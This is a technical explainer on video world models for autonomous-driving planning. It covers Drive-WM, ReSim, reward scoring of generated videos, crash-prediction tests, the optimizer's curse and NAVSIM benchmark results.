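Drive-WM generates a video of what the car's cameras would record on each path under consideration, scores the videos, and picks the path whose video scores highest. Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *Driving into the Future*, present it as the first use of a driving world model to plan this way. They trained and tested it on nuScenes, a public dataset of 20-second drives filmed by six cameras that together cover every direction.

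Drive-WM is meant to make end-to-end planners safer. Such a planner is a single network that takes in sensor data and outputs a path. It learns by copying human drivers, who rarely stray from the middle of the lane, so its training data contains few examples of how to recover. In one demonstration, moving the car half a metre to the side was enough to make such a planner produce an unreasonable path.

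### From three paths to one

The candidate paths come from VAD, an end-to-end planner that Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *VAD*, trained to follow three commands: turn left, turn right and go straight. The loop works as follows:

1. VAD takes the current camera images and proposes one path for each command.
2. Drive-WM turns each path into a series of small movements (Δx, Δy), one per time step.
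3. The video model generates a multi-camera video for each series.
4. A reward function scores the videos.
5. Drive-WM keeps the path with the highest score and repeats the process from the end of it.

In Wang and colleagues' illustration, going straight looks safe in the first round. In the second, going straight would bring the car too close to the vehicle ahead, so Drive-WM moves to the left lane and overtakes.

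The repeated choices form a tree, and Drive-WM extends only the best path. With three options per round, three rounds take 9 videos, whereas exploring every branch would take 3 + 9 + 27 = 39. However, Drive-WM can discard a path that scores slightly worse now but would leave the car better placed later.

Drive-WM also has few options to choose from. VAD gives each direction only one speed profile, so Drive-WM cannot compare braking with keeping speed on the same route, whereas the rule-based planner PDM-Closed can with its five target speeds. If VAD's straight path doesn't slow for a pedestrian, Drive-WM has no option to go straight and slow down.

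VAD also detects road users and predicts several paths for each, with probabilities. In training, it uses each one's most likely path to penalise plans that come too close. Drive-WM therefore adds video to a planner that already works with object trajectories.

### How the video is generated

Drive-WM is a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise. An encoder first compresses each frame into a smaller grid of numbers, the latent z. During training, the software mixes random noise ε into the latent:

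z_τ = α_τ z + σ_τ ε

Here τ is the noise level, and α and σ set the proportions of image and noise. A network f receives the noisy latent and a set of conditions c, and learns to estimate the noise by minimising:

‖ε − f(z_τ; c, τ)‖²

To generate a video, the model starts from pure noise and removes part of the estimated noise in each of 50 steps. A decoder then turns the result into frames. Different starting noise gives a different rollout.

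For planning, Drive-WM's video model takes the current camera images, a short description of the weather and light, the ego vehicle's movement at each future step, and a drawing of the current object boxes and map lines. The boxes cover only the present moment, so the model has to predict where the objects go next.

Generating all six camera views together gave them a similar style, but the places where neighbouring views overlap did not match. Wang and colleagues therefore split the task. The model first generates three views that do not overlap (front, back left and back right), then fills in each remaining view from its two neighbours:

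p(all views | past) = p(three views | past) × p(other views | three views, past)

The consistency score is the number of matching points in neighbouring views divided by the number found in real images. The split raised this score from 46% to 94%. Without consistency, a car passing from one camera's view into the next could change shape or jump sideways, and software that combines the views would misplace it.

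The driving in the training data limits how well the model can follow an action, and most of the driving in nuScenes is gentle. According to the supplement to *Driving into the Future*, the researchers cut the drives into 1,048 clips, grouped them by speed and steering angle, and took 36 from each group, repeating clips where a group had too few. This gave 7,272 clips, which implies about 200 groups with an average of five different clips each. The model has therefore learned the results of unusual manoeuvres from very few examples, which is one reason video models can fail to follow a dangerous action.

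### Scoring the videos with an object detector

Drive-WM's reward function does not judge the images directly. It runs two existing networks on the generated frames: BEVFormer, which finds road users and places 3D boxes around them, and MapTR, which finds lane lines and road edges. It then calculates:

reward = object reward × map reward

The object reward depends on the lengthwise and sideways distance to other road users. The map reward depends on the distance to the kerb and on how well the path follows the centre of the lane. Multiplying the two rewards stops a good result on one from making up for a very bad result on the other. For example, a path with rewards of 0.9 and 0.2 has a higher sum than a path with 0.5 and 0.5, but it loses because its product is lower (0.18 against 0.25).

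Drive-WM detects objects only after it has predicted the video, whereas a trajectory forecaster detects them before predicting their movement. Both give the planner boxes with positions in metres. But Drive-WM's detector has to work on generated images, and any car it misses in them has no effect on the score.

Wang and colleagues measured how much harder artificial images are, using MapTR and a different object detector. They report mean average precision, here on a scale from 0 to 100:

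| Task | Real frames | Generated frames |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting road users | 37.8 | 20.7 |
| Detecting lane lines and road edges | 59.3 | 37.7 |

The test used real frames shrunk to the size of the generated ones, so resolution does not explain the gap. The video model also received the correct boxes and map for every future frame and only had to draw them. During planning it must predict the movement too, so the boxes recovered from its frames are probably less accurate.

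Chance also affects the scores. The paper's illustrations show one video per option, and the pedestrian from the earlier example might happen to wait in the video of one path and cross in the video of another.

### GPT-4V as a judge

Boxes and map lines leave out hazards such as spray from a sprinkler or a damaged road surface. Wang and colleagues therefore tried a more general way of evaluating the generated videos, using GPT-4V, an OpenAI language model that accepts images.

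In an example from the Drive-WM paper, a generated video shows a wet road with standing water. The researchers asked GPT-4V to describe the surface, then list possible ways of driving and the reward for each. GPT-4V gave positive rewards to steering around the puddle and to driving through it slowly, but a negative reward to driving through it at high speed, because the car could lose control.

This is sensible advice, and a reward based on distances to other cars could not have produced it. But a planner would need a number for each candidate path, and here two of the three options both got "positive". The researchers did not measure whether the car would drive better with this judge. The example also doesn't show that the prediction was useful, since the puddle was presumably visible in the current camera image. The images may not show how deep the water is either, as with the flood that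 swept away a Waymo car.

In later systems, the driving model itself evaluates the futures it generates. The model in *Learning Vision-Language-Action World Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) generates a future frame for its intended action, reasons about that frame and corrects its path. It had the lowest average path error and collision rate among the planners of its type in the comparison, though this test also used nuScenes.

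### Planning results on nuScenes

nuScenes planning tests are open-loop, and they measure the distance from the human driver's path and the rate of collisions with recorded road users. Wang and colleagues report averages over one, two and three seconds:

| Planner | Distance from human path | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| VAD, given the correct command | 0.72 m | 0.22% |
| VAD, random command | 1.02 m | 0.93% |
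| VAD, command drawn at its frequency in the data | 0.87 m | 0.47% |
| Drive-WM, map reward only | 0.85 m | 0.39% |
| Drive-WM, object reward only | 0.80 m | 0.27% |
| Drive-WM, both rewards | 0.80 m | 0.26% |

The "correct command" is the direction in which the human driver went. Drive-WM did not receive it and chose among the three paths using their videos. It did much better than guessing and almost as well as VAD with the correct command. A real car's navigation system normally supplies this command, so the experiment shows that the videos can replace information a planner would usually have, but not that they improve a planner that already has it.

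A simpler baseline is missing. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, count 87% of the test samples as driving straight ahead, so a planner that always chose "go straight" would usually be right. Its score can be estimated from the table. A random command is right a third of the time, which means that a wrong command must give an average distance of about 1.17 m and a collision rate of about 1.29%. Always going straight would then score:

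- distance: 0.87 × 0.72 + 0.13 × 1.17 ≈ 0.78 m
- collision rate: 0.87 × 0.22 + 0.13 × 1.29 ≈ 0.36%

This assumes that going straight where the road turns is no worse than the average wrong command, which may understate the error. Still, it suggests that Drive-WM's choices reduced collisions but may not have brought the car closer to the human path than a fixed rule would have.

The experiment also can't separate the value of the video from that of the reward. Wang and colleagues could have tested whether the video added anything by applying the same reward to the current map and VAD's own object forecasts.

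### Weaknesses of the test

Li and colleagues found that a car that holds its current speed and direction, whatever is in front of it, averages 0.83 m from the human path. Drive-WM averages 0.80 m. Holding course often takes the car over the edge of the road, but the usual nuScenes measures do not penalise that. The collision rates in the two papers are not comparable because Li and colleagues count collisions differently.

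Camera input matters little in open-loop evaluation on nuScenes. In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) matched the performance of camera-based planners with a small network that received only the car's own motion, such as its past path and speed. When Li and colleagues gave blank images to a version of VAD that receives the car's speed directly, the distance between its planned path and the human path rose only from 0.37 m to 0.46 m. Because a planner can do nearly as well without images, this test is poorly suited to measuring the benefit of predicting them.

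The recorded road users also never react to the ego vehicle, so the test, like the original NAVSIM, cannot measure one of the main benefits of an action-conditioned model.

*End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) defends open-loop testing as quick and still informative, and attributes its weaknesses to the choice of test data and measures. This is a fair point, and it is supported by NAVSIM's later design, which keeps recorded drives but removes most of the easy ones. The defence does not extend to the Drive-WM result, which relies on the data and measures the paper criticises.

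Wang and colleagues' other planning experiment used generated video for training. They simulated a car half a metre off its normal position and had VAD plan from there. VAD's distance from the human path rose from 0.72 m to 1.02 m and its collision rate from 0.22% to 1.59%. After further training on generated videos in which the car returns to its lane, the figures fell to 0.82 m and 0.91%. The same video model supplied the frames for both the test and the further training, so some of the original decline in performance may have come from the switch to generated images, and some of the recovery may have come from VAD adapting to them.

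### The time it takes to generate the options

A planner that replans ten times a second has 100 milliseconds for each cycle. *Vault* (2026) treats this rate as a requirement and meets it without video, taking 83 milliseconds with 64 candidate paths.

Wang and colleagues do not give a generation time for Drive-WM, but they call the computing cost of video generation "a challenging issue". A measurement on a newer and different model shows the scale of the problem. Ang, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Adaptive-WAM*, timed the five-billion-parameter video model Wan2.2 as it generated four seconds of video from one camera, at only two frames per second, on an A100 data-centre processor:

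| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Compressing the current image | 0.27 s |
| Removing noise in 40 steps | 12.05 s |
| Decoding the latents into frames | 0.90 s |
| Total | 13.22 s |

The network runs twice in each step, once with the conditions and once without, and the software uses the difference to make the video follow the conditions more closely. The 80 runs, at about 0.15 seconds each, take 132 planning cycles in total, during which a car at 15 m/s travels almost 200 metres. The four seconds of traffic that the video predicts would already have passed. Generating videos for three candidate paths, one after another, would take 40 seconds. Drive-WM uses 50 steps and six cameras but smaller images, so its generation time could be longer or shorter.

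Newer systems are much faster. *DriveWAM* (2026) needs only three noise-removal steps to generate a four-second clip. This takes 372 milliseconds, or 871 including the rest of its planning. *SV-WAM* (2026) plans with six cameras in 342 milliseconds, or 848 if it also computes the future video. The SV-WAM times exclude decoding, which a planner like Drive-WM cannot skip because its detectors need images. In Ang and colleagues' measurement, decoding alone took nine planning cycles.

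Some developers now call their video models real-time, but a planner needs faster generation than they mean by the term. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) reports 68 frames per second for one camera on one high-end processor. At the 30 frames per second of its training footage, four seconds of video takes about 1.8 seconds to generate. That is fast enough for a simulator, which only has to generate one future as fast as it plays, whereas a planner has to generate several before any of them begins. *ZYT-World* (2026), which cuts the generation of seven camera views from 40 steps to one, is also for simulation.

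More processors could generate the candidates in parallel, but each video would take as long as before. Many recent planners avoid this delay by not generating video while driving. *AlpaSafe* (2026), for instance, scores each candidate path directly from features of the current scene.

### Measuring distance in a generated frame

To find an object's position in metres, software has to start from where the object appears in the frame. On a flat road, a camera at height h with focal length f (in pixels) records a point at distance Z this many pixels below the horizon:

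y = f × h / Z

With a camera 1.5 m high and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the road surface 50 m ahead lies 1,000 × 1.5 / 50 = 30 pixels below the horizon. A small error in y changes the calculated distance by:

error in Z ≈ Z² / (f × h) × error in y

At 50 m, a one-pixel error therefore changes the distance estimate by 2,500 / 1,500 ≈ 1.7 m, and this error grows with the square of the distance. In *Vision-based ACC with a single camera*, Stein, Mano and Shashua analyse how this geometry limits a cruise control system that measures distance and speed with one camera.

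Generated frames are usually smaller than real ones. Drive-WM shrinks images from 1,600 to 384 pixels across, which reduces a focal length of 1,000 pixels to 240:

| Distance | Pixels below horizon, full size | Error per pixel | Pixels below horizon, Drive-WM size | Error per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 75 | 0.3 m | 18 | 1.1 m |
| 50 m | 30 | 1.7 m | 7.2 | 6.9 m |
| 100 m | 15 | 6.7 m | 3.6 | 28 m |

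A detector can't recover precision that the generated image never contained, even if it can locate an edge to a fraction of a pixel and use an object's size, the other cameras and earlier frames. If the video model draws a car's tyres one pixel too high, the car still looks normal, but the tyres' position in the image implies that it is almost 7 m farther away than it should be.

Misplacing the horizon also causes distance errors. If the car's nose dips by 0.1° under braking, everything in the full-size image shifts by 1.7 pixels, which changes the estimated distance of an object 50 m away by 2.9 m. In a generated video, the model also has to reproduce this dip correctly, or the detector will correct for a tilt that isn't in the picture.

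Position errors also cause speed errors, as in the following-distance example. When speed is calculated from two full-size frames half a second apart, a one-pixel error in one frame changes the result by 3.3 m/s for a car 50 m away. At Drive-WM's image size, the change is about 14 m/s, enough to make a stationary car appear to be moving at normal city speed. Averaging over several frames reduces random errors, but not consistent ones, such as when the model draws a car slightly too small in every frame.

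A driving system can measure some dangers without converting pixels to metres. In *Forward collision warning with a single camera*, Dagan, Mano and colleagues calculate the time to contact directly from a vehicle's size and position in the image. Suppose a car appears 36 pixels wide and, half a second later, 40. Its width has grown by a ninth, so if the closing speed stays constant, contact is 0.5 × 9 = 4.5 seconds away. The calculation needs neither the car's true width nor its distance, but measuring the second width as 39 pixels instead of 40 would change the answer to 6 seconds. It also doesn't measure how many metres of room a planner has to steer around the car.

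### What frames keep and what software has to recover

| Information | List of tracked objects | Generated frames |
|---|---|---|
| Distance and size | Stated in metres | Software must calculate them from pixels |
| Speed | Stated for each object | Software must compare several frames |
| Identity over time | A label links the boxes, unless tracking fails | Software must match objects between frames |
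| Hidden objects | The tracker can keep a box for them | No pixels until they reappear |
| Posture, gaze, brake lights | Missing unless engineers add them | Visible if the model draws them correctly |
| Puddles, debris, damaged road | Usually missing | Visible if the model draws them correctly |

Hidden objects are a particular problem for a model that generates long videos in pieces. Drive-WM produces eight frames at a time and starts each new clip from the last frames of the previous one. If a van hides a pedestrian in those frames, the next clip may show an empty pavement when the van moves away. A tracker could have kept her bounding box in place while she was hidden.

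The extra detail in frames is useful only if it affects the choice of path. Drive-WM's standard reward uses boxes and map lines, so a brake light or a turned head can affect it only indirectly. If the current image shows the brake lights of the car ahead, a well-trained video model should generate a future in which that car slows down. The detector then finds a shrinking gap, and the path gets a lower score. Video prediction could therefore use a cue that no engineer had thought to label, and still give the planner a distance in metres. Wang and colleagues did not test how often this happens, and their average scores would hardly show it because the test was mostly straight driving.

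## ReSim: what video models show when the planned action is dangerous

A planner that compares generated videos, as Drive-WM does, can reject a dangerous path only if the video of that path shows the danger. Cars in recorded driving data rarely leave the road and almost never collide, so a video model trained on that data may generate a video in which a dangerous path looks safe.

### Why careful driving is misleading training data

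Suppose a fleet records 1,000 encounters like the one with the roadside pedestrian. She crosses in 300 of them, and every driver brakes; in the other 700 she waits, and every driver keeps speed. A model that reproduced these recordings perfectly would show her waiting in every rollout for "keep speed", even though she crosses in 30% of encounters. The drivers kept their speed because she waited, but the model would predict from the steady speed that she will wait. *MotionLM* reveals the ego plan one step at a time to avoid the same error.

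Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, call the general problem the action-coverage gap. A model trained on recordings is reliable only for the combinations of situation and action that drivers chose. A planner also needs predictions for other combinations, and no recordings exist to check those predictions.

The bias can also make a safe action look dangerous. Drivers brake hard mostly when something is wrong, so a network that predicts collisions can learn to associate braking with crashing. *SAFER* counters this by penalising its risk network during training whenever extra braking raises the predicted risk.

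### Adding bad driving from a simulator

*ReSim* (Yang, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) fills part of the gap with simulated driving. The paper compares its model, also called ReSim, with Vista, a 2024 video world model that generates front-camera footage and accepts a planned path. Six of Vista's eight authors also worked on ReSim. In one example, the planned path steers the car off the road. ReSim shows the car leaving the road, while Vista does not follow the steering.

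ReSim learns from three sources, cut into clips of 4.9 seconds:

| Source | Clips | Who is driving |
|---|---|---|
| OpenDV (web videos) | 4 million | people |
| NAVSIM | 85,000 | people, with recorded paths |
| CARLA (a driving simulator) | 88,000 | a rule-based expert, and an agent that picks steering and speed at random |

The random agent supplies the crashes and off-road trips. All the simulated driving together makes up only about 2% of the clips. Training starts from CogVideoX, a general model that turns text into video, and has three stages:

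1. The model learns from the web videos to continue a scene from its past frames and a text command such as "turn left".
2. Yang and colleagues add the NAVSIM and CARLA clips and give the model the car's future path as a series of points. They hide the path in half of the NAVSIM clips, so that the model can also predict without one. They never hide it in the CARLA clips, because nobody could guess a random swerve from the images. Most of the network stays fixed at this stage, and the images are small.
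3. They train the whole network at twice the image height and width.

The finished model takes nine frames and a four-second path and generates four seconds of video at ten frames per second.

Two further changes make the model concentrate on movement. When there is little noise, a diffusion model can remove it by averaging neighbouring frames, without learning how anything moves. Yang and colleagues therefore raise the share of training examples from the noisier half of the range from one half to two thirds. They also add a loss term that compares changes between frames instead of the frames themselves:

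‖(predicted frame i+j − predicted frame i) − (real frame i+j − real frame i)‖²

Here the "frames" are compressed latents, and j runs from 1 to 4, so the term covers both quick and slower movements.

### Does the generated car follow the planned path?

To measure this, Yang and colleagues compared the motion in generated videos with the intended path on 540 samples from a Waymo dataset that ReSim had not trained on (lower is better):

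| Video | No path given | Human driver's path given |
|---|---|---|
| Vista | 5.68 | 1.89 |
| ReSim without simulated driving | 1.47 | 1.18 |
| ReSim | 1.13 | 0.86 |
| Real recording | 0.58 | 0.58 |

The real recording does not score zero either, so part of every score is measurement error. When a path is given, ReSim's score is 54% lower than Vista's. About two thirds of that improvement remains when ReSim is trained without simulated driving, so that part must come from other differences, such as the newer base model and the training method.

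One test used paths that human drivers had taken. For dangerous paths, people compared videos, and ReSim received the most votes both for realism and for following the path. Neither test measured whether other road users in the video behaved as they would have in reality.

Vista also followed instructions poorly in independent tests. Oefinger and colleagues gave Vista and a newer model, Epona, 400 scenes with commands of eight types, such as a left curve or a stop. Vista carried out the right type of manoeuvre in 33% of its videos and Epona in 54%, compared with 12.5% by chance. But Vista's videos were closer to real footage on two standard measures of visual quality, so a developer who chose between the models by appearance would have picked the worse one for planning.

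Zhou, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *DrivingGen*, compared 14 video models and found a similar trade-off. Half of the benchmark's 400 scenes come from the internet and include snow, floods and sandstorms. The other half come with a path to follow. A selection of the results for that half:

| Model | Type | Distance from real video (FVD, lower is better) | Average path error | Videos without an unexplained disappearance |
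|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kling 2.1 | general | 321 | 30.0 m | 97% |
| Wan2.2 | general | 194 | 27.4 m | 90% |
| Cosmos-Predict2 | robotics | 261 | 22.4 m | 90% |
| Vista | driving | 393 | 19.7 m | 87% |
| GEM | driving | 580 | 25.7 m | 75% |

Kling had the best average rank over all measures, but Vista had the smallest path error of the 14 models. An average error of 20 m over 100 frames is still far too large for a planner that must distinguish adjacent lanes. Some of the error comes from the software that recovers the path from the video, which works badly on blurred or distorted footage. General models may also be at a disadvantage if they work from a text description of the movement instead of exact positions.

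The last column matters more for safety than for visual quality, because if the car ahead vanishes from a generated video, the space it occupied looks clear. A vision-language model classified each road user that disappeared as having moved out of view, gone behind something or vanished. By this measure, road users vanished in about one in eight of Vista's videos and a quarter of GEM's.

### Video2Reward: turning a video into a score

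Drive-WM scores its videos by running object and lane detectors on them, while ReSim's scoring network, Video2Reward, converts a video directly into a single number. Video2Reward combines DINOv2, a large image network trained on general pictures and kept fixed, with a small network trained to predict CARLA's infraction score. That score penalises collisions, driving much too slowly, and other faults. CARLA can generate any number of crashes for training, each with the correct score. Yang and colleagues rely on DINOv2's general features to make the scoring work on realistic images as well as simulated ones.

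Video2Reward needs no camera geometry, so it avoids the step in which a one-pixel error becomes a distance error of several metres. However, it outputs no position or gap that a safety rule such as RSS could check, and an engineer who disagrees with a score has less to inspect.

The researchers used the score to choose between two existing planners, Transfuser and LTF, in 300 NAVSIM scenes where one planner failed and the other succeeded. The share of correct choices in this table is an estimate that assumes a correct choice scores 94.2 on average, the result for always choosing correctly, and a wrong one 0.7, a figure derived from the planners' own averages.

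| Method | PDMS | Estimated share of correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| Transfuser alone | 47.7 | – |
| LTF alone | 47.2 | – |
| Vista's reward | 59.2 | 63% |
| Averaging the two planners | 66.8 | – |
| ReSim without simulated driving | 69.7 | 74% |
| ReSim | 74.1 | 79% |
| Always the better planner | 94.2 | 100% |

Vista's reward did better than choosing between the two planners at random, but worse than averaging them without any prediction. Removing the simulated driving from ReSim's training lowered the score by 4.4 points, which is the clearest evidence that bad driving in the training data helps a planner reject bad options. ReSim still picked the failing planner in roughly one scene in five. The scenes were unusually hard, so the gain would be much smaller in ordinary traffic, where both planners usually succeed.

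In ReSim's best-known planning result, the model generates one video with no path given, and a second network works out what path the car must have taken in it. Using only the front camera, this planner scored 86.6 on NAVSIM's standard test, compared with 84.6 for LAW, the best earlier planner in the comparison that used a world model, and 84.0 for Transfuser, an end-to-end planner. A planner with the same path-finding network but no generated video scored 78.4, so the prediction was clearly useful. But the planner doesn't reject any plans, and the video model is imitating good drivers, which is what recorded driving teaches best, so the result is little evidence of how the model handles a dangerous plan.

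### Half a second before a real crash

The most direct evidence on dangerous plans comes from accident footage. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) points out that recordings lack bad outcomes as well as bad actions. When a recorded situation becomes dangerous, somebody usually brakes or swerves in time, so a model trained on such footage learns what follows danger mostly from cases that ended well.

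The researchers tested Vista, GEM and their own "neutral world model", which they had trained on nuScenes and about 6,200 clips of real crashes, with extra weight on the parts of the image that contain road users. They took 100 dashcam videos in which the car carrying the camera crashed, and gave each model a single image from shortly before the crash and the path the car actually took. They then checked by eye whether the generated video contained a collision. They also ran the models on ordinary clips without a crash.

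| Model | Crash shown, 0.5 s before a real one | Crash shown in safe dashcam clips |
|---|---|---|
| Vista | 9% | 2% |
| GEM | 12% | 2% |
| Neutral world model | 86% | 8% |

Vista and GEM most often avoided the crash by departing from the path they were given for the ego vehicle, for example by stopping it. In other videos, the vehicle ahead matched the ego vehicle's speed so that the gap never closed, or the whole scene froze. These three outcomes accounted for nearly two thirds of the scenes. In the rest, the other road user changed course or vanished. When a van crossed in front of the ego vehicle, Vista removed the van and GEM stopped the ego vehicle.

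The test is somewhat harsh, because one image does not show how fast anything is moving. The safe clips were ordinary driving with no near misses, so the 8% does not measure how often the neutral model would predict a crash when the driver narrowly avoided one. Frequent false alarms would make a car brake for no reason, the problem that led Uber to delay its emergency braking.

The neutral model was also better for choosing a path. In 200 NAVSIM scenes where only one of two planners succeeded, choosing between their paths using the neutral model's videos gave a PDMS of 78.3, compared with 63.7 using Vista's. The best possible score was 95.9. Both selections used the same scoring formula, so the difference comes from the videos.

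The team then drove a van at low speed towards a pedestrian dummy on a wheeled cart. At 60 moments from six trials, each model had to choose between driving on and braking, and the safety driver's action counted as correct. Before the dummy moved, Vista was right every time and the neutral model 90% of the time. In all three of its mistakes, the neutral model chose to brake just before the dummy set off. Once the dummy was crossing, the neutral model chose to brake every time and Vista only 30% of the time. In Vista's videos the dummy often stayed at a constant distance, as though it were backing away from the van.

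The models did not control the van, and the neutral model could not have, because it takes 23 seconds to generate a 25-frame video.

### Why the best-looking video is often wrong

Even if a model overestimates scores as often as it underestimates them, a planner that picks the highest-scoring action will tend to pick one whose score is too high. Suppose braking for the pedestrian always scores 85. Driving on scores 100 if she waits and 0 if she crosses, which averages 70, as in the PDMS example. The planner generates one video for each of several slightly different ways of driving on, and the video model has exactly the right odds of her crossing.

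| Ways of driving on | Chance that at least one video shows her waiting | Average real score of the chosen path |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 74.5 |
| 3 | 97% | 70.4 |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 70.0 |

The planner should always brake, which would score 85. Instead, it chooses an action whose predicted video happens to show nothing going wrong. The predicted score is 100, but the actual score is about 70. Considering more options makes the result worse, because each one is another chance to generate a video that happens to show no problems.

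*SAFER* states the general rule, known as the optimizer's curse. If a model's errors average zero for every candidate path, then on average:

predicted score of the chosen path − its real score ≥ real score of the best path − real score of the chosen path ≥ 0

With three ways of driving on, the planner overestimates its choice by 29 points on average and loses 15 by not braking.

Generating more videos per path reduces random errors. In the case with three options, generating 16 videos of each lowers the probability of wrongly driving on from 97% to about 27%. More videos do not reduce errors caused by missing training data, which are concentrated in the unusual paths a planner will try when searching for a better one. ReSim's random driving and the crash footage both reduce these errors where they are largest.

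Trajectory forecasts can also mislead a planner. If a forecast wrongly leaves a space empty, the planner will favour a path through it. But such a planner usually checks every path against the same forecast, so adding similar paths does not create more chances for a random error to make one look safe.

### Errors that grow over long rollouts

When a model generates a long video in pieces, as Drive-WM does, small errors feed into every later prediction, as *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) explains. If each step adds an error ε and multiplies the existing error by L, the total after n steps is:

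ε × (1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹)

With ε = 5 cm and L = 1.1, the error is 0.8 m after 10 steps and 22 m after 40 steps. With L = 1, it would be only 2 m after 40 steps. Training adds to the problem. As the survey *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) describes, models usually learn from short clips of real footage and then have to continue from their own imperfect output.

Oefinger and colleagues measured how far the generated car strayed from its commanded path. The average error grew by about 1.1 m per second for Vista and 0.5 m per second for Epona. The average error stayed within half a lane width (1.8 m) for 1.6 seconds with Vista and 3.2 seconds with Epona. A car braking at 3 m/s² from 15 m/s needs five seconds to stop, so neither model could reliably show the whole manoeuvre.

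Newer training methods reduce the drift. *HorizonDrive* (2026) trains its model to recover from its own errors and reports steady image quality over 19 successive pieces of video, while an earlier method's quality kept falling. But steady image quality does not guarantee that the cars are in the right places. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) notes that researchers have no shared definition of stability, so claims about different models are hard to compare.

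Drift over half a minute is a minor concern for a planner that keeps replanning from real images. ReSim also generates its four seconds in one piece. Long rollouts matter much more in a simulator, where a whole drive may consist of generated frames.

### Does predicted traffic react to the car?

A trajectory forecast that ignores the ego plan has a comparable fault, since its predicted road users never react to the ego vehicle. Suppose the ego vehicle wants to merge at 15 m/s, 20 m ahead of a car travelling at 20 m/s. A constant-velocity forecast predicts that the car will hit the ego vehicle after four seconds, so the planner rejects the merge. But a driver who takes a second to react still has 15 m left and needs to slow at only 5²/(2 × 15) ≈ 0.8 m/s², which takes little more than lifting off the accelerator. A planner with this forecast may wait indefinitely at the end of the slip road.

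Its errors are easier to contain, however. The planner calculates the ego vehicle's movement from physics, so the car cannot leave its path unnoticed, as it does in Vista's videos. If the forecast is made without the plan, the plan also cannot affect where a pedestrian is predicted to be. If her predicted box is on the path, the collision check will find it.

Many video simulators share this fault. Seo, Seo and colleagues (2026) explain in *BirdDreams*, a project by Nvidia and the Korean university KAIST, that such simulators often need other vehicles' future positions as input. If those positions come from a recording, the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements even when the ego vehicle does something new.

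BirdDreams predicts the other vehicles itself. From one camera image, it generates two videos together, one from the car's camera and one from above. The video from above shows vehicles as simple coloured shapes on a map about 69 m across. Two networks exchange information throughout generation. Motion is easier to learn in the top-down view because its scale is fixed, unlike that of a camera image.

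The fixed scale also helps the model follow a planned path. The software shifts and rotates the latest top-down frame to show how the scene would look from each point on the path if nothing else moved. The network then only has to add the traffic's movement. On one of Nvidia's datasets, the average path error was 3.8 m, compared with 5.9 m for a similar model without the top-down view and 9.7 m for Vista.

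In the paper's examples, a driver behind slows down after the ego vehicle cuts in, and a crossing car stops when the ego vehicle fails to yield. When there is no room to react, some rollouts end in a collision. Seo and colleagues also showed 25 people pairs of videos in which the ego vehicle departed from its recorded path. The viewers judged the surrounding traffic more realistic in BirdDreams in 57% of 375 comparisons and in the model without a top-down view in 24%. The other 19% were ties. They faulted BirdDreams for a missing reaction in 11% of comparisons and the other model in 19%. The model in *CausalDrive* (2026) also predicts other vehicles' reactions without being given their future positions, and it generates at least 12 frames per second.

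People can judge whether a reaction looks natural, but not whether that particular driver would have braked. This matters because a model can also overstate how readily others give way. Most recorded cut-ins end with the driver behind making room, so a model could learn that drivers always do. If the gap in the merging example were 6 m instead of 20 m, a driver who took a second to react would have 1 m left and would have to brake at 12.5 m/s², more than an ordinary car can manage. A planner would accept that merge if its forecast had the driver always making room, but would reject it using the constant-velocity forecast.

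## NAVSIM results: does predicting the future raise planning scores?

Most planners since Drive-WM use prediction in ways that take less compute than generating a video of each option. Some generate a single future and plan from it. Some learn to predict video during training but don't generate it while driving. Others predict a latent representation of the future.

Many of these systems have scores on NAVSIM, the benchmark that tests one four-second plan against a recorded drive. *PlanWAM* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 93.8 out of 100 for its planner, which predicts a latent future. But DrivoR, a planner in the same comparison that predicts no future, scores 93.1. The human drivers' paths score 94.8.

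The systems also differ in their cameras, network sizes, training data and ways of picking a path, so their scores are weak evidence of whether prediction helps. Experiments that change only the prediction are more informative. In these experiments, prediction usually helps, but it adds about a point or less to planners that are already good.

### Policy World Model: ten frames before every plan

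Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *From Forecasting to Planning*, present Policy World Model, which predicts about one second of video each time it plans. It uses only a front camera and works in four steps:

1. It takes in two seconds of video, the car's current motion and a navigation command.
2. It generates a short text description of the scene.
3. It predicts the next ten frames.
4. It calculates a four-second path from the description and the predicted frames.

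The network can do this in under a second because it compresses the frames heavily. It divides a frame of 224 × 128 pixels into 28 squares and represents each square by one of 8,192 codes. It predicts all 28 codes at once and doesn't turn them into an image while driving. The compressed frame may leave out a distant pedestrian, who fills only a small part of one square.

Zhao and colleagues first trained the network on 1,747 hours of driving video from YouTube. Up to half of the codes stay the same from one frame to the next, so a network can do fairly well in training by copying the last frame. To discourage this, the researchers gave more weight to codes that change. Video training raised the NAVSIM score from 77.8 to 80.7 without this weighting and to 88.1 with it.

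They also varied how many frames the network predicts before it plans:

| Frames predicted | No at-fault collision | Progress | PDMS | Time per plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.0 | 82.4 | 87.3 | 0.57 s |
| 5 | 98.4 | 81.5 | 87.7 | 0.69 s |
| 10 | 98.6 | 81.8 | 88.1 | 0.85 s |
| 15 | 98.7 | 81.4 | 88.0 | 0.97 s |

When the planner predicts ten frames, it collides less often, makes a little less progress, and scores 0.8 points higher overall. Predicting the frames adds 0.28 seconds on an A800 data-centre processor, but the planner is too slow to replan ten times a second even without them.

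Planning with a bad forecast can be worse than planning without one. On nuScenes, a version without the YouTube training had a collision rate of 0.90% when it planned directly and 1.26% when it predicted frames first. With all the training video, predicting frames first reduced the rate from 0.13% to 0.07%.

The forecast does not take a planned action as input, so the network cannot use it to compare braking with keeping speed. It shows one likely future, including how the ego vehicle will probably move. Some of the benefit may therefore come from predicting what a human driver would do, as with ReSim's best NAVSIM score.

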